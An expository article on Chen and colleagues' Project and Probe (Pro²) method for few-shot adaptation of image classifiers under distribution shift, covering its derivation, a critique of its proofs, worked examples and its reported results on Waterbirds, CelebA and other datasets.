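# Annie S. Chen's "Project and Probe" method for adapting a model with few labelled examples

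## The problem and the two-step method

Project and Probe, or Pro², is a method for adapting an image classifier to new conditions using only a handful of labelled images from those conditions. Annie S. Chen, Yoonho Lee, Amrith Setlur, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn, of Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley, proposed it in February 2023 and presented the final version as a spotlight poster at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The method first uses old, plentiful data to find a few features that predict the label. It then uses the new images only to decide how much weight to give each feature. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee et al., 2024) gives the example of a hospital whose imaging software differs slightly from the software used to produce the training set, and which cannot easily get many new labelled samples.

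### Birds, backgrounds and four examples

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), they cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto scenery from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird, with ocean or lake behind waterbirds and bamboo or broadleaf forest behind landbirds. A classifier could therefore get 95% of the training images right from the background alone.

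A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the data at hand but may not do so elsewhere. Shortcuts occur in real datasets as well as artificial ones. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that were supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

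The 4,795 images are the source data. The few labelled images from the new conditions are the target data, and any difference between the two sets of conditions is a distribution shift. Chen and colleagues build three targets from the Waterbirds test set. In the spurious target the background always matches the bird, in the minority target it never does, and in the balanced target it does half the time.

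Pro² works on embeddings of images rather than on their pixels. A backbone, a large network already trained on a great many other images, turns each image into a list of numbers called its embedding. In the paper's example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, becomes an embedding of length D = 1,024. The usual next step is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the embeddings while the backbone stays fixed. The probe multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "waterbird" if the total passes a threshold.

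The main alternative is fine-tuning, which also adjusts the backbone's parameters. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared it with probing on ten datasets in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Fine-tuning was on average 2 points more accurate than probing on familiar data and 7 points less accurate on shifted data. Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features of its training images more than those of unfamiliar images, so the same classifier no longer suits both.

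A probe can still overfit when there are very few target examples, even though it looks like the safer choice. Suppose there are four target images, two of each kind of bird. The probe has 1,024 weights to set and only four labels to set them with. Unless the four embeddings happen to be linearly dependent, some choice of weights will reproduce any labelling of them exactly, including one with every answer reversed, and the exact solutions fill a space of 1,020 dimensions. If both waterbirds happen to face left and both landbirds right, the probe can fit its data perfectly using the direction of the beak. A penalty on large weights will single out one solution, but it selects by the size of the weights, which doesn't depend on whether a feature is relevant to the kind of bird. The 4,795 source images contain plenty of information about which features are relevant to the label, but a probe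 fitted to the target images alone doesn't use it.

### What counts as success

Formally, the method uses N labelled examples from a source distribution and M from each target distribution, where M is far smaller than N and often smaller than D. After adapting to a target, the classifier is scored by its average accuracy on new images from that target.

Researchers studying spurious features often train a model once, on source data, and judge it by worst-group accuracy. For Waterbirds, they sort the test images into four groups by bird and background and take the lowest of the four accuracies. Relying on the background always counts against a model on this measure, because it leads to errors on birds that appear on the wrong background. On the measure that Chen and colleagues use, relying on the background may help, since the spurious target contains no such birds.

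"Project and Probe" argues that adapting is necessary because no single function can do well on every target. This is strictly true of one of the paper's datasets, the 4-way collages, where each image consists of four small pictures. All four predict the label in the source data, but only one does in each target, so no classifier fixed in advance can rely on the right picture in every target. The claim is less true of Waterbirds, because a classifier that recognised every bird correctly would do well on all three targets without adapting. The argument there must depend on birds being harder to recognise than scenery.

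### Where the idea came from

Pro² grew out of two lines of work, one of which is last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and her co-authors trained an ordinary image network on Waterbirds and then tested it on the same kind of birds against plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. They also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared against its matching background. That network scored 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on the grey ones. Evidently it had learned to recognise birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

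Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), discards the final layer and fits a new one on a small set in which all four groups are equally common. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Chen and colleagues compare their method with a baseline they also call DFR, but theirs is an ordinary linear probe, fitted on whatever target data are available, over a backbone that they do not fine-tune on the source data.

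Later work has qualified the 2022 result. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), DFR's accuracy on a dataset of coloured digits dropped substantially when the mix of images within a group changed.

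The other line trains many different classifiers and picks one afterwards. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, introduced the 4-way collages and found that standard networks used only the easiest of the four pictures, a handwritten digit. Whenever the digit stopped being informative, those networks did no better than chance. So they trained 32 classifiers side by side and added a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same changes in the input. For two classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$ and an input $h$, the penalty is

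$$\delta = \nabla_h g_1(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_2(h),$$

the dot product of their gradients. Someone then has to choose among the 32, using information from outside the source data, such as a small validation set from the new conditions.

Pro² is closely related to this approach. For a linear classifier with a single output score, the gradient is the weight vector, so the penalty becomes the dot product of two weight vectors. Pro² requires that dot product to be exactly zero. It also blends its classifiers, whereas Teney and colleagues choose one from a finite collection.

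### Project, then probe

The user first runs every source and target image through the backbone $f$ once and stores the embeddings. All later steps are linear and need little compute.

The "project" step uses only source data. It looks for a direction $\Pi_1$ in the embedding space, a list of 1,024 weights, that predicts the source labels as well as possible. Then it looks for a second direction that does the same job as well as it can while standing at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on until there are $d$ of them:

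$$\Pi_i = \arg\min \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_S}\, L(\Pi_i(f(x)), y) \quad \text{subject to } \Pi_j \perp \Pi_i \text{ for all } j<i.$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, and $D_S$ is the source data. The constraint makes each new direction predict the label in a different way, since without it every direction would have the same optimum as the first. The procedure also ranks the directions, because each is the best one still available after the earlier ones are chosen. On Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues found that the earliest directions resembled a background classifier more than a bird classifier, though a few directions were enough to capture both.

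Two perpendicular weight vectors can still give correlated scores across real images. The paper's statement that each one carries information absent from the others is therefore an assumption about the data and does not follow from the vectors being perpendicular.

The "probe" step uses the target data $D_T$. Stacking the $d$ directions into one matrix $\Pi$ shrinks each embedding from 1,024 numbers to $d$, and an ordinary linear classifier $g$, the head, learns from those:

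$$g = \arg\min \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_T}\, L(g(\Pi(f(x))), y).$$

This is what the authors mean by "interpolating". With two directions, the head learns weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ and a threshold term $b$, and the score of an image is

$$a_1\,\Pi_1 \cdot f(x) + a_2\,\Pi_2 \cdot f(x) + b = (a_1\Pi_1 + a_2\Pi_2)\cdot f(x) + b.$$

The right-hand side is a single linear classifier on the original embedding, and its weight vector is a mix of the two directions. Suppose $\Pi_1$ mostly tracks the background and $\Pi_2$ mostly tracks the bird, though real directions may not separate the two so cleanly. On the spurious target the head can rely on $\Pi_1$, and on the balanced target it should rely on $\Pi_2$. The weights can also be negative, so the mix need not lie between the two directions, as the word "interpolating" suggests. On the minority target the background always indicates the wrong bird,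 so a negative weight on $\Pi_1$ makes it an excellent predictor.

The user sets the projection dimension $d$. At $d = 1$, the head learns only a scale and a threshold. At $d = D$, it can express anything an ordinary probe can, so the projection only changes the coordinates. A smaller $d$ leaves less room to overfit the few labelled examples, but the projection may discard information needed for the target distribution.

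Even a small head can fail when trained on only four images. In a draw of two waterbirds and two landbirds from the balanced target, there is a one in sixteen chance that all four appear on their matching backgrounds. No method can then separate bird from background using those four labels alone.

### The code and the definition

The paper's appendix includes a short PyTorch listing of the project step for two-class problems, and it departs from the definition in two ways.

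In the definition, each direction is finished before the next is started, but the listing creates all $d$ directions at once and trains them together for 100 steps. After every step, it makes the directions perpendicular again with a QR decomposition, which factors the matrix of directions into $Q$, whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, and a triangular matrix $R$. In effect, this keeps the first direction's line, removes from the second any part along the first, removes from the third any part along the first two, and so on. Each direction also has its own loss, so later directions never disturb earlier ones, and given enough steps the joint training should reach the same result as the sequential definition. However, 100 steps may not be enough, because the later directions are adjusting to earlier ones that are still moving.

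The other difference is in the length of the directions. The text describes an orthonormal basis, meaning perpendicular directions of length one. The listing multiplies each column of $Q$ by the matching diagonal entry of $R$, which restores the length each direction had after the subtraction, so the directions stay perpendicular but no longer have length one.

This does not change which classifiers the head can express, since its weights can undo any scaling, but it can change which classifier the head learns. Chen and colleagues penalise large weights, and a longer direction needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so it is penalised less. Training tends to lengthen the directions that separate the source classes cleanly, because longer vectors give more confident scores and a lower loss. The listing therefore probably biases the head towards the strongest source predictors, which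 on Waterbirds include the background.

### Keeping the shortcut

Most methods for dealing with shortcuts try to get rid of them. Chen and colleagues want to keep them, because the shortcut may be the better predictor on some targets. In the introduction to the first version of the paper, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) wrote that conventional methods try to learn causal features, meaning the ones that determine the label. They objected that these features can be hard to identify and are sometimes less useful than shortcuts, and they italicized the sentence "Shortcut features can be useful in some situations". Among the works they cited as assuming the opposite is *Just Train Twice*, which Chen and Finn co-wrote.

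"Project and Probe" gives the example of a self-driving car that has to keep to its lane. The causal feature is the road markings, and the shortcut is the position of the other cars. In fog the markings may disappear, and it then makes sense to follow the car in front. The example is good, but Waterbirds is not much like it, because the bird is still visible there, though the background may be easier to read.

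The workshop version, *Project with Source, Probe with Target*, has the same opening about causal features and shortcuts. By May 2023, the abstract instead opened with transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model on a new task, and the cost of labelling target data. The ICLR version kept that opening. The hospital example replaced the one about a car in fog, and the abstract and introduction no longer mentioned causal features.

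The February introduction said that Pro² beat standard debiasing methods by 5–15% on data where the shortcut is more useful, but the final introduction gives the same range for few-shot adaptation in general. The two formulas did not change. The final paper still argues for keeping a diverse range of features that different targets might need, including the shortcut, but the published abstract does not mention the shortcut.

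## What the mathematical analysis shows

Chen and colleagues express the trade-off in choosing the projection dimension $d$ as a bound on the error after adaptation, then work out that bound for Gaussian data. Their analysis gives a good reason to keep very few directions when the target resembles the source, but much weaker reason to expect the later directions to be the right ones after a large shift. Two of the published proofs also contain mistakes.

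### Bias and variance

Write $\mathcal{L}_T(w)$ for the average loss, on new target images, of the linear classifier with weight vector $w$. The best such classifier on the full embedding is $w_T^*$. Pro² can only reach weight vectors that are mixes of its $d$ directions, a set known as their span, $S_d$. From $M$ target examples it learns one of these, $\hat w_d$, whose loss exceeds the best possible loss by

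$$\mathcal{L}_T(\hat w_d)-\mathcal{L}_T(w_T^*)=\underbrace{\min_{w\in S_d}\mathcal{L}_T(w)-\mathcal{L}_T(w_T^*)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_T(\hat w_d)-\min_{w\in S_d}\mathcal{L}_T(w)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The bias is the error caused by discarding directions, and it would remain even with unlimited target data. The variance comes from choosing among the remaining classifiers with only $M$ examples. Suppose a user keeps a single direction that tracks the background, and the target is the balanced version of Waterbirds. The variance is small, but the bias is large, because no scale or threshold makes a background detector classify the birds. When $d=D$, the bias is zero and the variance is that of an ordinary linear probe.

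Strictly speaking, these quantities are called approximation error, which is the error due to restricting the set of classifiers, and estimation error, which is the error due to limited data. In *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, Brown and Ali (2024) reserve "bias" for the error of a learning procedure's average prediction over all the training sets it might have received, and "variance" for how much its predictions change from one training set to the next. They prove that approximation error is only one component of bias and that estimation error contributes to both bias and variance. The looser usage is common, though, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, treats the two pairs of terms as synonyms.

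### The general bound

Proposition 1 in the paper limits the bias, $b_d$:

$$b_d\le L\,\lVert (I-P_d)\,w_T^*\rVert_2 .$$

The matrix $P_d$ projects a vector onto the span of the kept directions, so $(I-P_d)w_T^*$ is the part of the best target classifier that lies outside that span. Chen and colleagues call its length the nullspace norm. The constant $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with a classifier's score.

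The reasoning is short. Take the best target classifier and delete the part outside the kept directions. The head can learn what remains, and the scores change only by the contribution of the deleted part. If that part is short, the scores barely change and neither does the loss. (This also requires that embeddings not extend very far along the deleted part, a condition missing from the proposition.)

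When there is no shift, the first direction is the best target classifier, so the bias is zero at $d=1$. Random directions do much worse. On average, $d$ random directions out of $D$ capture a share $d/D$ of a vector's squared length, which leaves a nullspace norm of roughly $\sqrt{1-d/D}$ times the length of $w_T^*$. With 16 random directions out of 1,024, the missed part would be about 99% as long as $w_T^*$. The paper's appendix uses this factor, but the main text uses $\sqrt{D-d}$, which is at least 1 whenever a direction is missing, so its bound is never tighter than the full length of $w_T^*$.

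Theorem 2 adds the variance. For a loss that never exceeds $B$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and ignoring constant factors,

$$\mathcal{L}_T(\hat w_d)-\mathcal{L}_T(w_T^*)\lesssim \lVert (I-P_d)w_T^*\rVert_2+\frac{\sqrt d+B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt M}.$$

Only the first term depends on the shift. The part of the second term that depends on $d$ is $\sqrt{d/M}$, so twice as many directions need twice as many target examples to keep this part the same size. With four target images, this part is 16 for an ordinary probe on 1,024 numbers and 1 for a head on four numbers. The ordinary probe would need 1,024 images to bring it down to 1.

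These figures show how the bound scales and do not predict actual losses. Comparing the two methods' upper bounds also cannot prove that one method has lower error, since the true error of either may be far below its bound.

### A mistake in the variance term

The $\sqrt{d/M}$ comes from Lemma 7 in the appendix, and the proof of that lemma is wrong. Chen and colleagues assume that no entry of an embedding exceeds some constant, then conclude that the projected embedding's length is at most $\sqrt d$ times that constant. But the embedding has $D$ entries, so its length can be as much as $\sqrt D$ times the constant, and projecting it doesn't necessarily shorten it.

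An embedding of 1,024 ones has a largest entry of 1 and a length of 32. If the single kept direction points along this embedding, the projection also has length 32, but under the lemma it should be at most 1. With the correct factor, the variance term becomes $\sqrt{D/M}$, which does not depend on $d$, so the theoretical benefit of projecting disappears.

The lemma can be repaired with the stronger assumption that each of the $d$ numbers left after projection is bounded by a constant. The projected embedding then has length at most $\sqrt d$ times that constant. The rest follows from a standard bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of predictors can fit random labels. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of this bound. For linear predictors with weight vectors of length at most $W$, on $n$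 inputs of length at most $X$, the complexity is at most $XW/\sqrt n$. Setting $W=1$, $n=M$ and $X$ of order $\sqrt d$ gives $\sqrt{d/M}$.

The assumption is plausible for embeddings whose variation spreads fairly evenly over many directions, but it is not guaranteed. The standard result depends on the length (norm) of the input vectors and has no separate term for how many numbers they contain. If a user scaled every embedding to length one, the result would give $1/\sqrt M$ for an ordinary probe on all 1,024 numbers. Projecting to four numbers would improve this only if the smaller classifier could also work with smaller weights.

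### The Gaussian model

To make the bias more concrete, Chen and colleagues consider a model in which the two classes are equally common and the embeddings of each form a Gaussian cloud. The clouds have different centres, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, but the same shape, described by the covariance matrix $\Sigma_S$. In the target distribution, the centres stay the same but the shape changes to $\Sigma_T$. They call this a shifted homoscedastic Gaussian model, where "homoscedastic" means that both classes have the same covariance.

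The best linear classifier for such data has long been known. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the direction

$$\Sigma_S^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

which favours features whose class averages are far apart relative to their spread. Corollary 9 in the paper states that the first Pro² direction is exactly this one. With $d=1$, then, Pro² amounts to running LDA on the source data and using the target examples to set a scale and a threshold.

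If $v_S$ and $v_T$ are the LDA directions for source and target, each scaled to length one, Lemma 10 limits the bias by a multiple of

$$\lVert (I-v_Sv_S^\top)\,v_T\rVert ,$$

which is the sine of the angle between them. A small change in the best direction therefore causes only a small bias. However, the proof uses only the first direction and then observes that adding more cannot increase the nullspace norm. The limit is the same for $d=50$ as for $d=1$. Nothing in the lemma shows that the second direction, or the fiftieth, brings the classifier any closer to the target.

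The authors also tested the model on synthetic data with 20 features, keeping 1, 2, 5, 10 or all 20 directions and using between 2 and 8,192 target examples. The three targets were identical to the source, moderately shifted and severely shifted. On the identical target, one direction reached the best accuracy even with small target sets. On the shifted targets, using too few directions could leave accuracy more than 40 points below the best, regardless of the number of examples. The more severe the shift, the more slowly the nullspace norm fell as directions were added. Keeping all 20 directions, which in effect means not projecting at all, worked best on the severely shifted target.

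They then used the remaining error at the largest target size to estimate the bias, and found that it rose roughly in line with the nullspace norm. This supports using Proposition 1 as a guide, since the proposition only sets an upper limit and the true bias could have been much lower. But the data came from the same Gaussian model as the theory, so the test gives no evidence that real embeddings fit that model.

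The model keeps class averages fixed, so it can represent a shortcut that becomes noisier but not one that reverses. Waterbirds breaks this assumption because the average background for each class moves when the background stops matching the bird, and on the minority target it reverses.

### The bound with KL divergence

Corollary 3 replaces the nullspace norm with a direct measure of shift, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from source to target, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the appendix's version, the excess loss is at most of order

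$$\sqrt{1-\frac dD}\cdot \mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\Vert\, p_T)+\sqrt{\frac dM}.$$

Chen and colleagues derive the first term of this formula for random projections. The formula therefore cannot explain why Pro² should do better than a random projection, which is one of the baselines in their experiments.

The bound isn't correct for random projections either. When source and target are identical, the KL divergence is zero, so the formula gives zero bias for every $d$. Yet a single random direction out of 20 will almost never be the best classifier, with or without a shift. The mistake is in the final step of the proof. The bias and the KL divergence are each at most a multiple of the trace of $\Sigma_T^{-1}$ (the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries), but this doesn't imply that the bias is at most a multiple of the KL divergence.

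### A worked example with two features

None of these results describes the second direction, so the following example calculates one. The example and its arithmetic do not come from any of the papers.

Suppose an embedding has one feature for the bird, one for the background and 1,000 noise features, all varying independently within each class. The bird feature averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with variance 1. The background feature averages +1 over water and −1 over land, with variance 0.25, so the background is easier to identify than the bird. The noise features have mean zero and variance 1. In the source data, waterbirds always appear over water and landbirds over land.

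Dividing each mean by its variance gives the first direction, (1, 4) in bird and background, which relies mostly on the background and puts no weight on the noise. The second direction must be perpendicular to the first, and the most predictive choice is (4, −1), which relies mostly on the bird. Adding four times the second direction to the first gives (17, 0), a classifier that ignores the background. Two directions out of 1,002 are therefore enough to express any mix of bird and background.

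The accuracies below assume enough target data to set the weights well. The threshold is zero because logistic regression would place it there in this symmetrical example.

| Target | First direction only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Balanced | 53.9% | 84.1% |
| Minority | 91.0% | 98.7% |

On the balanced target, classifying by the first direction alone is right 98.7% of the time when the background matches the bird and 9.0% when it doesn't, which averages to about 54%. The best classifier uses only the bird and reaches 84%. On the minority target, the head can give the first direction a negative weight and reach 91% without using the second.

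A single direction ($d=1$) does worst on the balanced target, even though the shortcut's behaviour differs more from the source on the minority target. Proposition 1 explains this by the angle between the first direction and the best classifier, which is about 76 degrees on the balanced target but only 28 degrees on the minority target, because the probe can reverse a direction by giving it a negative weight. This angle is a better guide to how many directions are needed than "severity of shift", which is only a rough guide.

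### When the second direction is arbitrary

If only the background's variance changes, to match the bird's variance of 1, the first direction becomes (1, 1). In any direction perpendicular to it, a weight on the bird comes with an equal and opposite weight on the background, so their contributions to each class's average cancel in the source data. The two classes therefore have the same average score along every remaining direction.

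*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing chosen information from embeddings, proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean. In the example, the classes have identical distributions, and therefore equal means, along the remaining directions, so Pro² cannot use the source labels to choose among them and the second direction is arbitrary.

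The useful choice would be (1, −1), since combining it with (1, 1) separates the bird from the background. But the perpendicular directions span a 1,001-dimensional space, and a random one would have on average about a thousandth of its squared length along (1, −1). With $d=2$, accuracy on the balanced target would most likely stay near the 71% that the first direction gives alone, though the bird feature alone gives 84%. On the minority target, the first direction does no better than chance.

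Perpendicular weights therefore do not guarantee distinct information. In the first version of the example, Pro² separated the bird from the background because their variances differed. When independent features have equal variances, every informative direction combines them in the same proportions, so Pro² cannot separate them, however many there are.

Variance also depends on the scale of the embedding. A user could "whiten" the embeddings with a linear transformation that gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations. An ordinary probe loses nothing, since its weights can undo the transformation. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that using the LEACE method to erase a two-class label from whitened data removes at most one direction. With squared loss, that is Pro²'s first direction, and all its later directions would be arbitrary.

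Real embeddings are not whitened by default. On Waterbirds, a few directions captured both bird and background. The orthogonality constraint alone would not have produced that result, so the Waterbirds embeddings evidently have the uneven shape that the method needs.

According to Theorem 6 in the appendix, the project step maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the projected features and the label, which measures how much the features reveal about the label. The gap between the bound and the true value is at most a constant. With two classes, however, the label contains at most one bit of information, so any projection comes within one bit of the best. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless the constant is well below one bit, and the paper doesn't give its value. The authors also note that the project step may recover two directions when only one belongs in the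 ideal set.

### A feature that the source labels do not reveal

Pro² chooses its directions before using any target data, so it may discard information needed only for the target. Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023) prove that this can happen in *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*. Their method, MixPro, trains a classifier on blends of source and target embeddings.

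The analysis uses a model with three perpendicular directions, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Each source example has its label along either $v_1$ or $v_2$, with equal probability, and a little random noise along $v_3$. In the target, $v_1$ and $v_3$ swap roles, so the label lies along $v_2$ or $v_3$ and $v_1$ is noise. Half of the target examples can therefore be classified only by using $v_3$, which is unrelated to the label in the source.

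Theorem 5.1 states that, with unlimited source data, little noise and squared loss, Pro² has a target error of at least about 0.5, whereas MixPro's error approaches zero as the target set grows. The first Pro² direction is $v_1+v_2$, which predicts the labels of examples labelled along $v_2$ almost perfectly. Its score is close to zero for those labelled along $v_3$, which gives a squared error of about 1 on that half and an average of 0.5 over both halves. Accuracy would be about 75%, since guessing gets half of the second group right.

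The result depends on the length of the later directions. Once a direction must be perpendicular to $v_1+v_2$, it cannot predict the source label, so any score it gives adds to the squared error. In the proof, Xue and colleagues let each of these directions shrink to zero, which minimizes the error if their length is unconstrained. No component along $v_3$ then remains, whatever the value of $d$.

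But the text of the Pro² paper describes directions of length one, which can't shrink. The second direction would then be the one that adds the least error, which is $v_3$, the "lost" feature, because the noise along it is small. A head with $d=2$ could therefore solve the problem. At $d=D$, unit-length directions lose no information in any dataset. The theorem therefore holds for the formula without a length constraint and fails for the orthonormal version. The paper's code, which lets lengths vary, lies somewhere between the two. A direction that doesn't help on source data may become very short during training, and the head would then make little use of it.

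The concern still applies after the correction when $d$ is small. In the three-direction model, $v_3$ comes second only because it has little noise. A real embedding may contain hundreds of other directions that are equally uninformative about the source labels, and nothing in the project step ranks the one needed for the target ahead of the rest.

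## What the authors' experiments found

Pro² works only if the few directions that predict the source labels also contain the information needed to predict the target labels. Chen and colleagues tested this on six image datasets. With four labelled images, Pro² clearly outperformed an ordinary probe on every Waterbirds and CelebA target, but with 64 images that lead was about three quarters smaller. Part of the lead also comes from the weakness of the probe, which on some targets did worse than a classifier trained without any target data.

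### Datasets, baselines and cost

Waterbirds and the 4-way collages are two of the six datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. Its three targets follow the same pattern as those for Waterbirds. Camelyon17 consists of medical images from several hospitals. One of its two targets comes from the same distribution as the source data, and the other comes from a different hospital.

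The remaining two datasets have many classes and a single target each. Living17 has 17 categories of animal, and the target contains different kinds of animal within each category. FMoW has satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, and the target images come from Africa.

For the first four datasets, Chen and colleagues adapted to each target with 2, 8, 32 or 128 images per label, or 4 to 256 images in total for a two-class problem. For Living17 and FMoW, they used 1, 2 or 5 per label. They repeated each experiment ten times and tested on the remaining target images.

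Chen and colleagues compared Pro² with DFR (the ordinary linear probe), Teney and colleagues' method, and random projection, which replaces the directions Pro² learns with random ones.

The experiments needed little compute. Once the embeddings were stored, nearly 30,000 training runs took less than 24 hours on four ordinary CPUs, or about three seconds per run.

### Accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA

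Each pair of figures below gives the percentage accuracy of DFR and then Pro². The second column is for a classifier trained only on the source data.

| Target | No target data | 2 per label | 8 per label | 32 per label | 128 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, spurious | 97.6 | 88.3 / 97.9 | 92.3 / 98.0 | 94.6 / 98.2 | 97.3 / 98.2 |
| Waterbirds, balanced | 86.1 | 82.4 / 94.1 | 86.8 / 94.2 | 90.4 / 94.1 | 94.0 / 94.4 |
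| Waterbirds, minority | 75.1 | 83.2 / 91.0 | 91.5 / 91.2 | 94.9 / 94.5 | 96.8 / 96.9 |
| CelebA, spurious | 97.8 | 94.5 / 97.8 | 96.8 / 98.1 | 97.1 / 97.9 | 97.9 / 98.8 |
| CelebA, balanced | 59.9 | 60.1 / 77.4 | 66.3 / 78.2 | 72.3 / 79.4 | 78.4 / 81.8 |
| CelebA, minority | 22.6 | 84.8 / 89.1 | 89.0 / 91.3 | 94.5 / 93.4 | 95.9 / 96.4 |

Pro²'s average lead over DFR across the six targets is 9.0 points with 2 images per label, 4.7 with 8, 2.3 with 32 and 1.0 with 128. Chen and colleagues say that the benefit shrinks as the target dataset grows, and that more complex targets need more directions and therefore more data.

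On the minority targets, Pro² soon loses its lead over DFR as labelled images are added. DFR is slightly ahead on Waterbirds with 8 and 32 images per label, and on CelebA with 32. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't fit the paper's statement that Pro² "significantly outperforms" DFR across all the targets. The averages in the table do support the weaker claim in the caption of the main results figure, that Pro² is best or tied for best on each dataset.

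According to the abstract, the improvement is 5–15% when target data are limited. Pro² leads by at least 5 points in eight of the 24 comparisons above, and seven of those eight use 2 or 8 images per label. The largest lead, 17.3 points on balanced CelebA, is above the abstract's range.

On the other two datasets, Pro²'s lead is always less than 5 percentage points. On Living17, it raises accuracy from 87.1% to 91.2% with one image per category, but only from 98.8% to 99.2% with five, and random projection also reaches 99.2%. On FMoW, the gains are 2.7, 4.7 and 2.1 points, and the best accuracy is only 37.2%.

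The range is therefore fair for very small target sets on Waterbirds and for balanced CelebA, but too generous for few-shot adaptation in general. Chen and colleagues had already given the same range in February 2023, before they added Living17 and FMoW. *Project with Source, Probe with Target* gives it for eight distribution-shift settings.

### How much comes from adapting

DFR is a weak baseline when there are only four labelled target images. On balanced Waterbirds it scores 82.4%, while the source classifier, which doesn't use those images, scores 86.1%.

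This matters most on the spurious targets, where the shortcut still works. With two images per label, Pro² beats DFR by 9.6 points on the spurious Waterbirds target, but it beats the source classifier by only 0.3. On the spurious CelebA target, it doesn't beat the source classifier at all. The first version of the paper emphasized targets where the shortcut is useful, but adapting is hardly necessary there.

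Adapting does help on the other targets. Compared with the source classifier, Pro² with four images adds 8.0 points on balanced Waterbirds, 15.9 on the minority target and 17.5 on balanced CelebA. Users also may not know in advance which kind of target they have, so one method that does well on all of them is useful.

The gains on the collages are also large. Accuracy rises from 75.9% to 98.0% when only the handwritten digit is informative, from 71.8% to 90.9% when only the CIFAR picture (a small photograph of an object or animal) is, and from 61.3% to 85.0% when only the picture of clothing is. The table of these results omits the fourth target, in which only the picture of a house number is informative.

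On Camelyon17, the dataset closest to the hospital example in the paper's introduction, accuracy at the new hospital rises only from 93.1% to 93.5%. The source classifier already scored within a point of its 93.7% on familiar data, so there was very little lost accuracy for any method to recover.

Chen and colleagues do not say how many target images they used in the comparison with the source classifier. Their Pro² figures for Waterbirds (97.9%, 94.3% and 97.0%) are close to those for 128 images for each of the two labels, so even the 0.4-point gain at the new hospital may have required 256 labelled images.

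### Which parts of the method matter

Pro² differs from DFR in using fewer directions and in using source labels to choose them. Random projection also uses fewer directions but chooses them without source labels, so it separates the two effects. On balanced Waterbirds with two images per label, random directions give 82.9% accuracy, almost the same as DFR, and on balanced CelebA they give 59.2%, slightly worse than DFR. Nearly all of Pro²'s lead on those targets must come from how it chooses its directions. On the Waterbirds minority target, however, random projection scores 88.1%, so about 5 of Pro²'s 7.8 points over DFR don't require source labels.

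Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most and ignores the labels. With two images per label, it scores 81.5% on balanced Waterbirds and 61.4% on balanced CelebA, while Pro² scores 91.8% and 76.5%. The directions with the most variation are evidently not the ones that predict bird type or hair colour.

Chen and colleagues also removed the requirement that the directions be perpendicular. Without it, the method was good enough on some milder shifts but often failed on severe ones. In the first version of the paper, they also measured how similar the learned directions were, using the cosine of the angle between them. Without the requirement, the directions were all much alike and closer to the shortcut than to the feature for the bird. With it, the directions had little in common, and some were close to the shortcut while others were close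 to the feature for the bird.

This comparison shows that repeating one direction many times is not enough. The method of Teney and colleagues is another way to make directions differ. Chen and colleagues report that Pro² does better than that method on average on three of the four datasets, mainly when there are more target data. On severe shifts, such as the minority targets and the collages where clothing or the CIFAR picture is informative, Teney's method stayed inaccurate even with a large target set.

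This gap is puzzling because Xue and colleagues describe the two methods as nearly equivalent for linear models. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the difference between a penalty, which may restrict a classifier only partly, and a strict constraint. If so, a stronger penalty might close most of the gap.

Two further tests covered more conditions but did not isolate the cause of Pro²'s results. Chen and colleagues tried five backbones on Waterbirds and CelebA, from the small ResNet18 to the large vision transformer used in the main experiments, and Pro² became more accurate as the backbones improved. They plotted results only for Pro², so the test doesn't show whether it still outperforms DFR with a weaker or stronger backbone. They also tried four other pairs of label and shortcut in CelebA, such as wavy hair with high cheekbones, and report that Pro² again did best overall.

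### How many directions to keep

Chen and colleagues tried 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and all 1,024 directions. A single direction worked best on the spurious targets of Waterbirds and CelebA. The minority targets and the harder collages needed more directions and more target images. This is the bias-variance trade-off that their analysis predicts.

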